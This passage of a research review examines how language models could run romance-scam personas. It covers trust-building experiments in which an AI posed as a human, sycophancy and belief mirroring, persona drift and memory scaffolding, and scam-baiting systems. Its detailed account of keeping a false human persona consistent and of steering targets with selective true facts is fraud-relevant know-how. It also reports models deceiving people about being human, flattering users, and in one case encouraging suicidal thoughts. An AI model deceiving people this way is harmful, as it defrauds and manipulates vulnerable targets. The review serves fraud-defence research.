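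Both partners followed a seven-day plan for building trust, adapted from scammers' playbooks but limited to friendship. The AI persona followed the pattern that theories of disclosure describe, beginning with icebreakers and small facts about itself, then moving on to hobbies and childhood memories. On the fourth day, it pretended to be ill and reflective to attract sympathy. Software around the model supplied a memory of earlier days, delayed its replies by a few minutes, and restarted the conversation after long silences unless the participant had signed off.

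At the end of the week, participants rated both partners on several scales from 1 to 5. On average, they gave the model 3.78 for trust and the human 3.31, according to Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, an article for the magazine WIRED. The paper reports these tests of the difference:

| Scale | Example of what it measures | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
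| Emotional trust | Feeling able to confide in the partner | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| Connection | Feeling less lonely after talking | 0.020 | 0.54 |
| Reliableness | Expecting the partner to keep promises | 0.076 | 0.40 |
| Virtual trust | Feeling comfortable sharing personal details online | 0.085 | 0.39 |
| Overall trust | Average of the scales | 0.007 | 0.64 |

The paper labels the effect sizes *r*, but the numbers match Cohen's *d*. Here, *d* is the average difference between each participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. An effect of 0.64 is fairly large, but with 22 participants the estimate is imprecise.

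The model scored higher on every scale, but the differences in reliableness and virtual trust were not statistically significant. Testing four scales also makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear significant by chance. A strict correction for this requires a p-value below 0.0125, and only the difference in emotional trust meets that threshold. The model's advantage is therefore clearest in emotional trust, or whether participants felt they could confide in their partner. One participant called the model "a very good listener" and wrote of feeling heard and understood.

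Participants also wrote far more to the model. Gressel and colleagues report that it received 70% to 80% of participants' messages, "nearly 2x more" than the human. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a 70% share would be 2.3 times as many messages as the human received, and 80% would be four times as many. Greenberg gives the share as 80%.

This imbalance makes the trust scores harder to interpret. Participants may have written more to the model because they liked it, or come to like it because they wrote to it more. The software restarted conversations after long silences, which may have increased its share of the messages. The human partners texted as part of their regular work duties, so that other work would not keep them from replying. If they had exchanged as many messages with each participant as the model did, the gap in trust might have been smaller. An operator would benefit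 either way, since software can maintain that much contact with many people at once. But the experiment does not show that the model would earn more trust than a person from the same amount of conversation.

### Testing the difference in compliance

On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. Gressel and colleagues report that 46% of the 22 participants did so for the model and 18% for the human, or about 10 people compared with 4. They do not give a statistical test of this difference.

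Every participant received both requests, so a suitable test counts only those who agreed to one and refused the other. Participants who installed both apps, or neither, do not show which partner was more persuasive. If the partners were equally persuasive, each remaining participant would be as likely to have agreed to the human's request as to the model's.

Suppose that all four people who complied with the human also complied with the model. Six people then complied only with the model and none only with the human. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

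$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.03$$

The result is weaker if fewer people complied with both partners. The paper does not report how many did, so any row of this table is possible:

| Complied with both | Only with the model | Only with the human | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

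The difference is statistically significant only in the top row. That case is quite possible, because someone who installs an app for one new acquaintance may well do it for another. But if even one person complied with the human and not with the model, the p-value rises above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result suggests that the model was more persuasive but does not establish it.

The requests also differed in that the human recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app. On the fifth day, the AI persona had mentioned helping a friend to improve the productivity app, so installing it may have felt like a favour to someone who had worked on it. Some participants may also have had more use for a productivity app. The researchers told Greenberg that identical requests would have made participants suspicious. They could have avoided both problems by swapping the apps that the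 human and the model recommended for half of the participants.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not real scammers, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that experienced scammers would probably do better. Greenberg's article calls the human partner an expert in romance scams, which makes the model's success sound more impressive than it does in the paper. The article also credits the AI persona with coding its app, which in the paper the persona had only helped to improve. The abstract of the final version, which Gressel and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, keeps the figures of 46% and 18% and the p-value of 0.007 for overall trust.

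The study also required daily contact with both partners. Many real targets would have stopped answering after a day or two, and the experiment can't show how many of them a model would keep talking. Participants knew that a university was running the study, so they had some reason to think an app recommended during it would be safe. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending money to an investment site. The 46% therefore can't be used to estimate how many people would lose money to an automated scammer.

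## How models mirror a person's beliefs, and what this does to trust

Belief mirroring means expressing the same opinions and values as the person one is talking to. After a few weeks of daily messages, a target has usually mentioned many opinions about politics, money or religion, and a scammer can claim to share them. Language models often agree with a person without being told to. In experiments, people trust a model more when it agrees with their opinions, although agreement mixed with praise can seem insincere.

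### Agreement, framing and style

Suppose a man complains that banks care only about their shareholders, and asks why the interest on his savings has fallen. A model might agree with him and add that he is right to be angry. It might instead frame the answer from his point of view, describing the lower rate as a way for the bank to increase its profits and leaving out that the central bank has cut rates. In that case the model never endorses his opinion of banks, but it selects the facts that fit his opinion. A model might also copy his style, telling him in short, sarcastic sentences like his that his bank has done nothing unusual.

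Researchers call it sycophancy when a model's agreement or framing goes further than the facts warrant. Copying a person's style need not distort anything. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) use "agreement sycophancy" for replies that are too agreeable or flattering, and "perspective sycophancy" for replies that reflect the user's viewpoint too closely. They measured both and left the copying of style and tone to future research.

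A model can also flatter a user by contradicting them. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong", the model may reply that they did what was right for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this "social sycophancy", because the model affirms the user's actions and self-image instead of a particular claim. Tests that only check whether a model accepts false statements miss this kind of flattery.

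### Why models agree without being told to

Once a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human feedback. People rate or compare its replies, and the developers adjust the model to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. Since people tend to prefer replies that support them, this training rewards agreement as well as accuracy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated replies that endorsed their behaviour 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that criticised it. The effect can become strong enough that a developer withdraws an update, as OpenAI did in 2025 when an update to GPT-4o had become "overly flattering or agreeable" (Sun and Wang, *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, 2025).

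Human feedback is probably not the only cause of mirroring. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that a model may treat a stated opinion as a request for supporting examples. It also points out that a model trained to continue text may favour text consistent with what the user has already written.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that endorsing the user's actions was widespread. When people asked for general advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

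An operator can also instruct a model to mirror a person's beliefs. In an experiment, Sun and Wang told GPT-4o to find out what each participant thought of self-driving cars and then argue for that view.

Unlike ordinary sycophancy, deliberate mirroring can serve a purpose. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, simulates a sycophantic chatbot that supports whatever the user has just expressed, without trying to convince them of anything. Such a chatbot would be poor at fraud, because if a target wrote that an investment looked like a scam, it would agree. A fraudster needs a persona that agrees selectively, sharing the target's politics and complaints about banks but steering around doubts about the trading platform. A model's default agreeableness is therefore most useful to a fraudster during trust-building,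 before the target has anything to suspect.

### What models do with information about a user

Jain and colleagues tested whether models agree more with users when given information about them. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user had done anything wrong. Another model classified the replies, and it matched the majority of human judges in about 82% of a sample.

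Each model answered the requests under three conditions: without any earlier text, with a student's conversations in its context window, and with a short profile drawn from those conversations. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without earlier text, and the change in percentage points when the researchers added the conversations or the profile.

| Model | No earlier text | Conversations added | Profile added |
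|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

A user profile raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 30% to roughly 75% but did not significantly change GPT-5.1's, so more information about a user does not always make a model more agreeable. The figures for Llama 4 Scout are less reliable because the model produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations, and the researchers left those out.

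The researchers told the model to personalise its answer whenever they gave it a profile, and they suspect that such instructions contribute more to the large effect of profiles than the information in them. Two other results also suggest that the facts in a profile may not explain its effect. Models that understood a student's personality better did not agree with that student significantly more. Unrelated ChatGPT-generated conversations about factual questions and writing tasks also raised agreement, by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. Jain suggests in MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

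Framing did depend on how well the model could guess the user's politics. Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain a possible government policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration or taxes. The students compared explanations written with and without access to their conversations, and rated how closely each reflected their politics on a scale from 1 to 4. Access to the conversations made no significant difference overall. But the researchers also asked the models to guess each student's politics, and the students rated how accurate the guesses were. Explanations scored higher when the guess was very accurate than when the model declined to guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.25 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

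Students rated Claude's guess about their beliefs as at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 71%, even though most of their conversations were about coursework, cooking and other everyday topics. A target in a romance scam reveals far more. An operator who gives the model notes about the target is giving it something like a stored profile. The operator can also tell the model what the target believes, so the model doesn't have to guess.

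### Shared opinions and trust

People tend to like others who resemble them in attitudes, values and personality, which psychologists call the similarity-attraction effect. One explanation is that someone who shares our views makes us feel understood and confirms that our views are reasonable.

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether this extends to AI. They had 1,000 British adults talk with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a topic such as space exploration, higher taxes for the rich or the use of animals in research. The researchers randomly assigned the model an opinion for or against, and an extroverted or introverted manner, so chance determined whether it shared a participant's opinion or personality.

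Afterwards, participants rated the model from 1 to 5. The effects in this table are calculated from the paper's regression results and apply to a person whose opinion was one point from neutral on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Rating | Extra points for a model that shared the person's opinion |
|---|---|
| Trust | 0.53 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.52 |
| Competence | 0.43 |
| Satisfaction | 0.36 |

Participants also rated a model as warmer when it shared their opinion. The differences in trust and persuasiveness were about half a standard deviation, which is considerable for a chat of a few minutes. However, the opinions of the participant and the model together explained only about 5% of the variation in individual trust ratings.

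Matching the model's personality to the person's did little to increase trust. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted model equally, and introverts trusted the introverted model slightly less than extroverts did, the opposite of what similarity-attraction predicts. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may struggle to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. Extroversion was only one trait, so matching other traits might have more effect.

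The models that seemed most persuasive changed opinions least. In the regression, people who talked to a model they disagreed with moved about 0.35 points towards its position, while those who talked to one they agreed with moved only 0.05 points further the way they already leaned. Eder and colleagues suggest that AI may be unusually persuasive when it disagrees with people.

Another possible explanation is that people who give a strong answer to a survey tend to give a slightly milder one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. This drift would make a disagreeing model look more persuasive than it is, and an agreeing one less so. If the drift moved people 0.15 points towards neutral, both kinds of model would have had the same true effect of 0.20 points. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a group that answered the questions twice without discussing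 the topic.

For fraud, the increase in trust matters more than the change of opinion. A scammer who agrees with a target about taxes hopes the target will later listen to advice about investing. The experiment did not test this step, because the model never followed its agreement with a request or with advice on another subject.

### Agreement about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues studied agreement on a more personal subject than space exploration. They asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight turns. One version took the participant's side, and the other criticised the participant's behaviour.

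Participants whose side the model took were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In this experiment and a similar one with imagined conflicts, agreement raised trust in the model's abilities by 6% to 8% and trust in its integrity by 6% to 9%. Participants were also 13% more willing to return to an agreeing model with similar questions. This willingness to return may be the most useful effect for a scammer who needs the target to keep replying for weeks.

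These percentages compare replies that agreed with the person and replies that disapproved. Cheng and colleagues did not test neutral replies, partly because people tended to read them as approval. So some of the difference may come from annoyance at criticism, and agreement might gain less trust when compared with a polite, balanced reply.

The replies that took the participant's side also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which suggests how mirroring could isolate a target. If a daughter warns her father about his new girlfriend and the persona assures him that he has every right to be hurt, he may become less willing to make up with his daughter, who could have stopped the fraud.

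### From a known AI to a hidden one

The participants in these conversations knew they were talking to an AI, and the model did not ask them for anything. A scam persona claims to be human and eventually asks for money, so applying the results to covert deception is an inference.

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues narrows this gap. They gave 801 people an imagined conflict and a written reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. AI had generated all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs and others that an AI had. Supportive replies made people feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, to a similar extent in both groups.

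Participants trusted the writer of a reply more when they believed the writer was human, whether or not the reply supported them. On scales of up to seven points, this belief raised trust in the writer's integrity by 1.09 points, while supportive content raised it by 0.68. The belief had this effect even though participants only read a message from a stranger. Kleinert and colleagues similarly found that people felt closer to a partner they believed to be human. A persona that passes for a person would probably gain trust both by seeming human and by agreeing with the user.

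Agreement might also have less effect when people don't know they are talking to an AI. They may expect a chatbot to be polite, but wonder what an attractive stranger wants when he shares all their opinions. The experiment by Gressel and colleagues hid its AI, but both the model and the humans it was compared with followed a plan for building trust. The researchers did not vary how much either agreed with participants, so we cannot tell from the results what mirroring contributed. A direct test would need a longer experiment in which hidden models agree with some people and politely disagree with others before making the same harmless request.

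### How agreement becomes confidence

Agreement can also make a person more certain of something without giving them any evidence for it. Suppose a woman is 60% sure that a type of investment is safe. The odds in her mind are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. She mentions it to a new friend on three occasions, and each time the friend agrees. If she thinks that the friend is twice as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong, each reply should double her odds:

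$$\frac{0.60}{0.40} \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$$

Odds of 12 to 1 correspond to a probability of 12/13, or 92%. Her arithmetic is correct, but her conclusion depends on how the friend decides what to say. A persona that always agrees with her is as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, as it is for correct grammar once fraudsters write as well as everyone else, so she should still be 60% sure however many replies she gets.

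Real agreement usually gives a person a little evidence that she is right. If a friend agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong, the friend's agreement is 1.125 times as likely when she is right. Three independent judgements like this would raise her confidence to 68%, but that may be too high if all three come from one friend repeating the same opinion.

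Batista and Griffiths worked out what happens when a model selects evidence to fit a user's guess. In their analysis, a person has some initial information, *d*₀, and holds various hypotheses, *h*, with different degrees of confidence. The person states one of them, and the model replies with an example, *d*₁, chosen to fit it. If the person treats the example as an unbiased sample of the world, the average result is

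$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The average belief after the reply equals the person's belief before it. Imagine 1,000 people who are each 60% sure of the same idea. If each person's chance of speaking for the idea matches their belief, about 600 will speak for it and 400 against it, and each will receive examples that support the opinion they stated. The group learns nothing and its average belief stays at 60%, but individuals on both sides become more confident as the conversation continues.

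The researchers also tested this with 557 people, who tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and a model gave them further examples. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might then see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule.

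When an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 chose the examples, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points. When participants saw random sequences of even numbers instead, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. The random sequences often contradicted people's guesses, which helped them notice they were wrong.

The experiment shows that a model can keep people confident in a wrong idea using only true examples. A persona could do the same by forwarding genuine news stories about people who made money from cryptocurrency and none about those who lost it. However, the increase of 5.4 points in the experiment is far smaller than the jump from 60% to 92% in the invented example, and a number puzzle doesn't involve the emotions of a relationship.

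### Whether constant agreement arouses suspicion

A friend who agrees with everything may start to seem false. Sun and Wang examined this with 224 Americans, who discussed self-driving cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes. For some participants the model adapted to their opinion, and for others it gave both sides throughout. It also either praised participants warmly or kept to a neutral tone. Participants rated how authentic it seemed on a scale from 1 to 7:

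| Tone | Gave both sides | Adapted to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Praising | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

When the model adapted to people's views, it seemed less authentic if it also praised them, but more authentic if it did not. Trust followed the same pattern. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal, but that agreement and praise together make them wonder about the motive. Adapting also made participants less irritated and less inclined to argue with the model.

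This evidence is not very strong. The difference between the two tones is statistically significant (p = 0.033) but small, and participants rated the praising version only slightly more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 compared with 4.81). But a result from Cheng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In their experiment with 804 people, supportive replies in a plain, machine-like style increased trust in the model's integrity by 0.61 points. The reported coefficients imply that the same support in the voice of a close friend produced almost no increase.

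Gushing therefore seems to raise more suspicion than agreement does. Many people do not recognise agreement as bias. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often called the agreeing model "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it only echoed their own view.

Noticing a chatbot's flattery does not always help. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people discounted a chatbot that behaved like a "yes man", while others noticed its flattery and did not mind. They also describe two men who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Both came to suspect the chatbot was flattering them, but their delusions kept growing.

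Chandra and colleagues simulated how well a perfectly logical person could resist a sycophantic chatbot. The user began undecided about a claim and exchanged 100 rounds of messages with the chatbot. Its replies were sycophantic in some fraction of the rounds and impartial in the rest. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each fraction and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. When every reply was sycophantic and the user did not suspect it, this happened in half of the conversations.

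Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and who estimated from its replies how often it was, did much better. But when 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, they were still misled more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the danger declined because users easily detected such frequent agreement and stopped relying on the replies.

A chatbot restricted to selecting convenient true facts misled these wary users more often than one that invented facts, probably because selection leaves fewer statistical traces. Real people do not calculate as the simulated users did, and the simulated chatbot had no plan to deceive, but the simulations suggest that constant agreement is easier to detect than partial agreement supported by real facts. A contact who sometimes disagrees, or whose claims all check out, may still be telling the target what they want to hear.

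## How a false persona is kept consistent over weeks

A persona that agrees with a target about banks on Monday must still hold that opinion on Thursday, and its job, home town and family must stay the same too. Human operators use notes and scripts to stay consistent. A language model needs extra software because on its own it retains nothing between conversations, cannot track elapsed time and tends to return to the manner it learned in training.

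### What a model lacks

A model loses whatever drops out of its context window, and this matters more for invented facts than for real ones. If the model loses track of the target's daughter, her father will mention her again, but the persona's sister exists only in the transcript. If that part is missing when the target asks about the sister, the model will probably invent a different one.

A language model also can't tell whether a message arrived four minutes or four days after the last one unless software writes dates into the transcript. It writes only when it receives text, so software has to trigger any message that starts a conversation, such as one asking how the target's operation went on Monday.

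The style a model learned in training can also reveal that it isn't human. Gressel and colleagues, who had a model pose as a human texting partner for a week, note that models by default write long, flawless messages and send them at once. Their characters are also too logical. People forget things and contradict themselves in small ways, so a believable persona needs a consistent life story but not perfect consistency in everything else.

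A model's own style tends to return as a conversation goes on. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies began much like those of other models, then moved towards a style of its own, whatever the topic. In mixed pairs, some models influenced their partners' style. Those that debated Claude Haiku, for example, picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. The debaters had positions to defend but no invented biographies, so the experiment shows changes in style but did not test whether a model would forget personal details such as its home town.

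### What a long-running agent adds

An agent is a model together with software that decides what text the model receives and when. In the trial by Gressel and colleagues, the agent's memory was a text that the software put together for the model every morning. It contained the persona's life story, the plan for the day, a summary of each earlier day and the latest messages. The software added new messages to the end of this text during the day and kept the persona offline overnight.

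A written biography keeps a persona consistent on the facts it contains, but nobody can write down a whole life. *Victim as a Service* describes CHATTERBOX, a system that researchers at the University of California San Diego built to pose as fraud victims and keep scammers talking. Its 37 personas had set heights, families, careers, finances and favourite films. A scammer could still ask one of them about a childhood teacher, and the model would have to invent an answer. That answer would then have to stay in the conversation record so that the model could give the same one later.

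Summaries tend to lose such details because the model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the target will ask. "They talked about her family" is a fair summary of an evening's chat, but it omits the daughter's name. A mistake in the summary can do more damage than an omission, because later replies will repeat it as fact. The agent keeps the latest messages word for word, but they cover only a short period, so remembering what the target said last week depends on the summary.

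In pilot runs, the CHATTERBOX team found that the model wished scammers good morning in the evening, discussed weekend plans midweek and ignored gaps of several days for which a person would have apologised. Scammers sometimes deliberately ask questions that depend on the time, such as whether the target is still at work. The team therefore added the persona's local time to each message and gave the personas ordinary working hours and mealtimes.

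Some of the system's other errors were unrelated to memory. The model tried to send selfies on platforms where the system could not send them, so the team labelled each message with the name of its platform. The model also sometimes wrote the scammer's next message as well as its own, or added a comment on whether its reply was appropriate. The team reduced these two errors by restricting the output's format and checking it, but even one flirtatious message with such a comment attached would be strong evidence that a model wrote it.

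### Measuring persona drift

Even when a model gets every fact about its persona right, its behaviour may gradually depart from that persona, which researchers call persona drift. A shy character becomes talkative, or a blunt one starts to sound like a customer service assistant.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measure drift by asking the persona the same questions at intervals. Before the conversation begins, they ask about its worries, feelings and motives, and save the answers. After some number of turns, *t*, they ask again. An embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, then converts both sets of answers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The drift is

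$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}),\ E(A^{(t)})\right)$$

Here *A*⁽⁰⁾ is the first answer, *A*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the later one and *E* is the embedding. The cosine is 1 when the two lists, treated as arrows, point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the first answer's embedding is (4, 3) and a later answer's is (3, 4). Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the drift is 0.04. If an even later answer's embedding is (0, 5), its cosine with the first is 15/25 = 0.60 and the drift is 0.40.

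This measure takes little compute and needs no human judge, but it does not quite capture what a target would notice. "I grew up by the sea" and "I grew up in the mountains" have similar wording and the same subject, so their embeddings may be close even though the contradiction could expose the persona. The measure would also count a character as drifting if it sounded gloomier after bad news, although a real person would change in the same way.

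Direct questions about a persona can also miss drift. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, cite research in which models' answers about their persona still fitted it while their unprompted behaviour moved away from it. They therefore measured behaviour in 1,200 conversations, in which four models played pupils with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about their day at school. After every four turns, judge models rated how strongly the pupil's symptoms showed.

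Repeating the full persona description during the conversation reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. The best method reduced drift by 87%, using a separate model to identify which behaviours had faded or become exaggerated and write a specific correction. That model used the same kind of ratings that the researchers used to measure drift, so some of the reduction may reflect better scores on those ratings rather than a more consistent persona. No method removed drift completely, even though the conversations lasted only 28 turns.

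Two models in conversation can lose their roles more abruptly. Luo and Laban studied "echoing", in which one model starts speaking as if it had its partner's role. For example, a model playing a client who wants advice might start giving it. When the software stored the conversation in the usual way, human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. They found none when the software relabelled the messages so that each model could tell its own from its partner's. Because the fix can be this simple, a target cannot count on echoing to expose a false persona.

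### Which conversations cause drift

The subject of a conversation affects how far a model moves from its trained character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) recorded the internal activity of three openly available models while they played 275 characters, from an editor to a ghost, and while they acted as ordinary assistants. The difference between the average assistant and character states gives a direction called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how closely the model's internal state resembles its usual state as an assistant.

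The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant when helping with coding or writing. They moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, so drift in these tests was not purely gradual.

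The operator of a covert persona has the opposite problem, because the model must not slip back into acting like an assistant. Romance-baiting consists largely of emotional confidences, the kind of talk that moved these models away from the assistant persona. A practical request, such as help with a spreadsheet, might bring the assistant's manner back. This is an inference, because the experiment gave the models no false identity to maintain. A model that stops acting like an assistant may still fail to stay in character. In one conversation, a model drifted until it encouraged a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts, which would be disastrous for a real person and wouldn't help a fraudster get their money.

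### Why summaries do not reset drift

An operator might hope to restore a drifted persona by replacing the long conversation with a short summary. The best evidence on this comes from programmers' work with AI assistants. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 long sessions, most of them software projects. They copied a session partway through, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded the copy, so the question could not affect the rest of the session. A model might decline to name a favourite programming language in a new chat, on the grounds that it has no preferences, but answer "Python" after hours of work.

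The researchers also asked the questions after meaningless filler text of the same length, to separate the effect of the work from the effect of length alone. A judge model rated each answer from 0 (fully drifted) to 3 (fully in the assistant's manner). After one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after the filler.

When a session grows too long, the software replaces its older parts with a summary. The 57 sessions contained 169 such replacements. In tests with one model, Claude Sonnet 5, drift fell by an average of only 0.03 points after a replacement, which the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change. The drift was already present a tenth of the way through a session and did not build up after that, so there may have been little accumulated change for a summary to remove.

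The size of the effect is uncertain. Five judge models rated answers from the larger set of sessions, and their ratings differed even on whether the average shift was towards the assistant or away from it. The drift was in tone and stated preferences, while answers to direct questions about identity barely changed, so the results don't suggest that a model with a long history will suddenly give a different name.

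### When the persona's description goes missing

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, based on Claude Opus 4.5, suddenly stopped answering as Paul after a series of automated check-in messages. It referred to Paul as somebody else and told its user that it could not send messages on Discord, the chat service they were both using. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) traced the failure to the software, which had supplied Paul's description when the session started but left it out whenever the session resumed, even though the record of the conversation was still there.

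He recreated the situation in experiments. When the software supplied the description on every turn, none of 20 sessions went wrong. When it supplied the description only at the start and automated check-ins followed, 37 of 40 sessions showed at least one failure, such as treating Paul as another person. A single check-in was enough to cause a failure. But when a personal conversation with the user replaced the check-ins before the test, the agent never treated Paul as another person in 20 sessions, even without the description.

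A romance scam would produce plenty of personal conversation, so if the operator's software lost the persona's biography, the transcript might keep the persona consistent for a while. The persona might be more likely to slip when the model receives an automated message, such as a scheduled instruction to write to a silent target.

An agent can chat normally after losing its assigned identity, and the user may find out only by asking. After the user contradicted the agent, it resumed normal conversation in 13 of 37 sessions. Fraile Navarro then asked agents who was speaking. Of the 18 that seemed to have recovered, only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that had kept the description. These figures use a scoring scheme that he revised after the coders disagreed, but the original scheme gives almost the same result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. The experiments covered one model and one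 kind of software, whose developers have since corrected the fault.

These experiments on drift and identity all used ordinary assistants, openly artificial agents or characters in simulated conversations. No model tried to pass as human with a person who might grow suspicious. The experiments measure how much a model's behaviour changes, but a fraud depends on whether the target notices the change and how they interpret it.

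### Slips that people forgave

During the week of the trial by Gressel and colleagues, the model made mistakes that the researchers call glaring. It forgot a participant's name and introduced itself to someone it had already met. Participants readily accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today", and the model still earned more trust than the human partners did.

Such excuses work because people make the same mistakes. Most people have forgotten a new acquaintance's name, but far fewer have knowingly spent a week texting with an AI posing as a person, so a memory lapse is weak evidence of AI unless the target already has some reason to suspect it. Human scammers with dozens of conversations open presumably make the same mistakes and need the same excuses.

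Some participants had doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know about everything. One found the replies suspiciously nice and caring, and asked the partner whether he was using AI to write them. The persona answered that he was typing between work projects. The participant believed this, and later became convinced that the partner was a programmer who worked from home and missed his parents. Nearly all who voiced doubts eventually decided that their partner was human.

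At the end of the trial, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI. Of the 22 participants, 20 correctly identified which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. So the signs were visible, but participants had explained them away or had not known what they meant. They also had a much easier question to answer than a real target does, because they now knew that exactly one of the two partners was an AI.

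The researchers acknowledge that seven days is too short to test a persona that must last for months. They add that a scam may not need one to last that long, since the worker who builds the trust often only has to keep up the persona until a senior colleague takes over. The study also required daily contact, so a slip was less likely to end the conversation.

### Weeks of conversation with real scammers

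CHATTERBOX held longer conversations with people who had not volunteered to take part. Its personas had accounts on Truth Social and Bluesky and waited for strangers to write to them. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 suspected scam accounts contacted the personas, and the system talked with 568 of them.

| Conversations of at least ten turns | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from both sides | 44.3 | 487 |
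| Duration in days | 7.8 | 46.3 |

These figures show that a model can, at least with help, take part in a conversation for weeks without the other person leaving. The average is hard to interpret as a measure of how long a persona lasts, because the system never wrote again to a scammer who had fallen silent and the researchers ended some conversations. If a conversation stopped after four days, the scammer may have seen through the persona, found a richer target or lost access to the account.

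Researchers also approved the first ten exchanges with every scammer and checked later replies at regular intervals. They could choose among several drafts, edit one or write their own. The model cost about $2 a day for the whole system, not counting the reviewers' time. *Anansi* (2026) describes a similar system for fraudulent job offers, which stores a profile for each conversation and has a person step in when a reply seems suspicious or artificial. Because both systems rely on people, neither shows how long a model could keep up a persona unattended.

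*Victim as a Service* reports that most conversations between scammers and its AI system included a question testing whether the persona was genuine, ranging from hints to "are you a real person?" In 20.1% of conversations, the scammer asked for a selfie. The system sent an artificial one in 9.4% of all conversations, and on WhatsApp it met 83.7% of selfie requests. In early trials with older models, some scammers asked outright whether they were speaking to an AI. The paper gives no figure for how often scammers realised they were talking to a machine.

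Scammers may test whether someone is genuine without suspecting an AI, because they can also waste hours on a person who is leading them on or on another scammer. Some used "alaye", a word by which Nigerian fraudsters recognise one another. The model replied that it didn't know the word, which was probably the most convincing answer an innocent person could give.

The roles were also the reverse of those in a fraud. CHATTERBOX played someone who might have money, so the scammers had a strong incentive to overlook oddities and keep talking. They wrote about two messages for every one they received. A romance-baiting target hopes for affection instead of money. That hope may be just as good a reason to overlook a strange reply, but these conversations can't show that it is.

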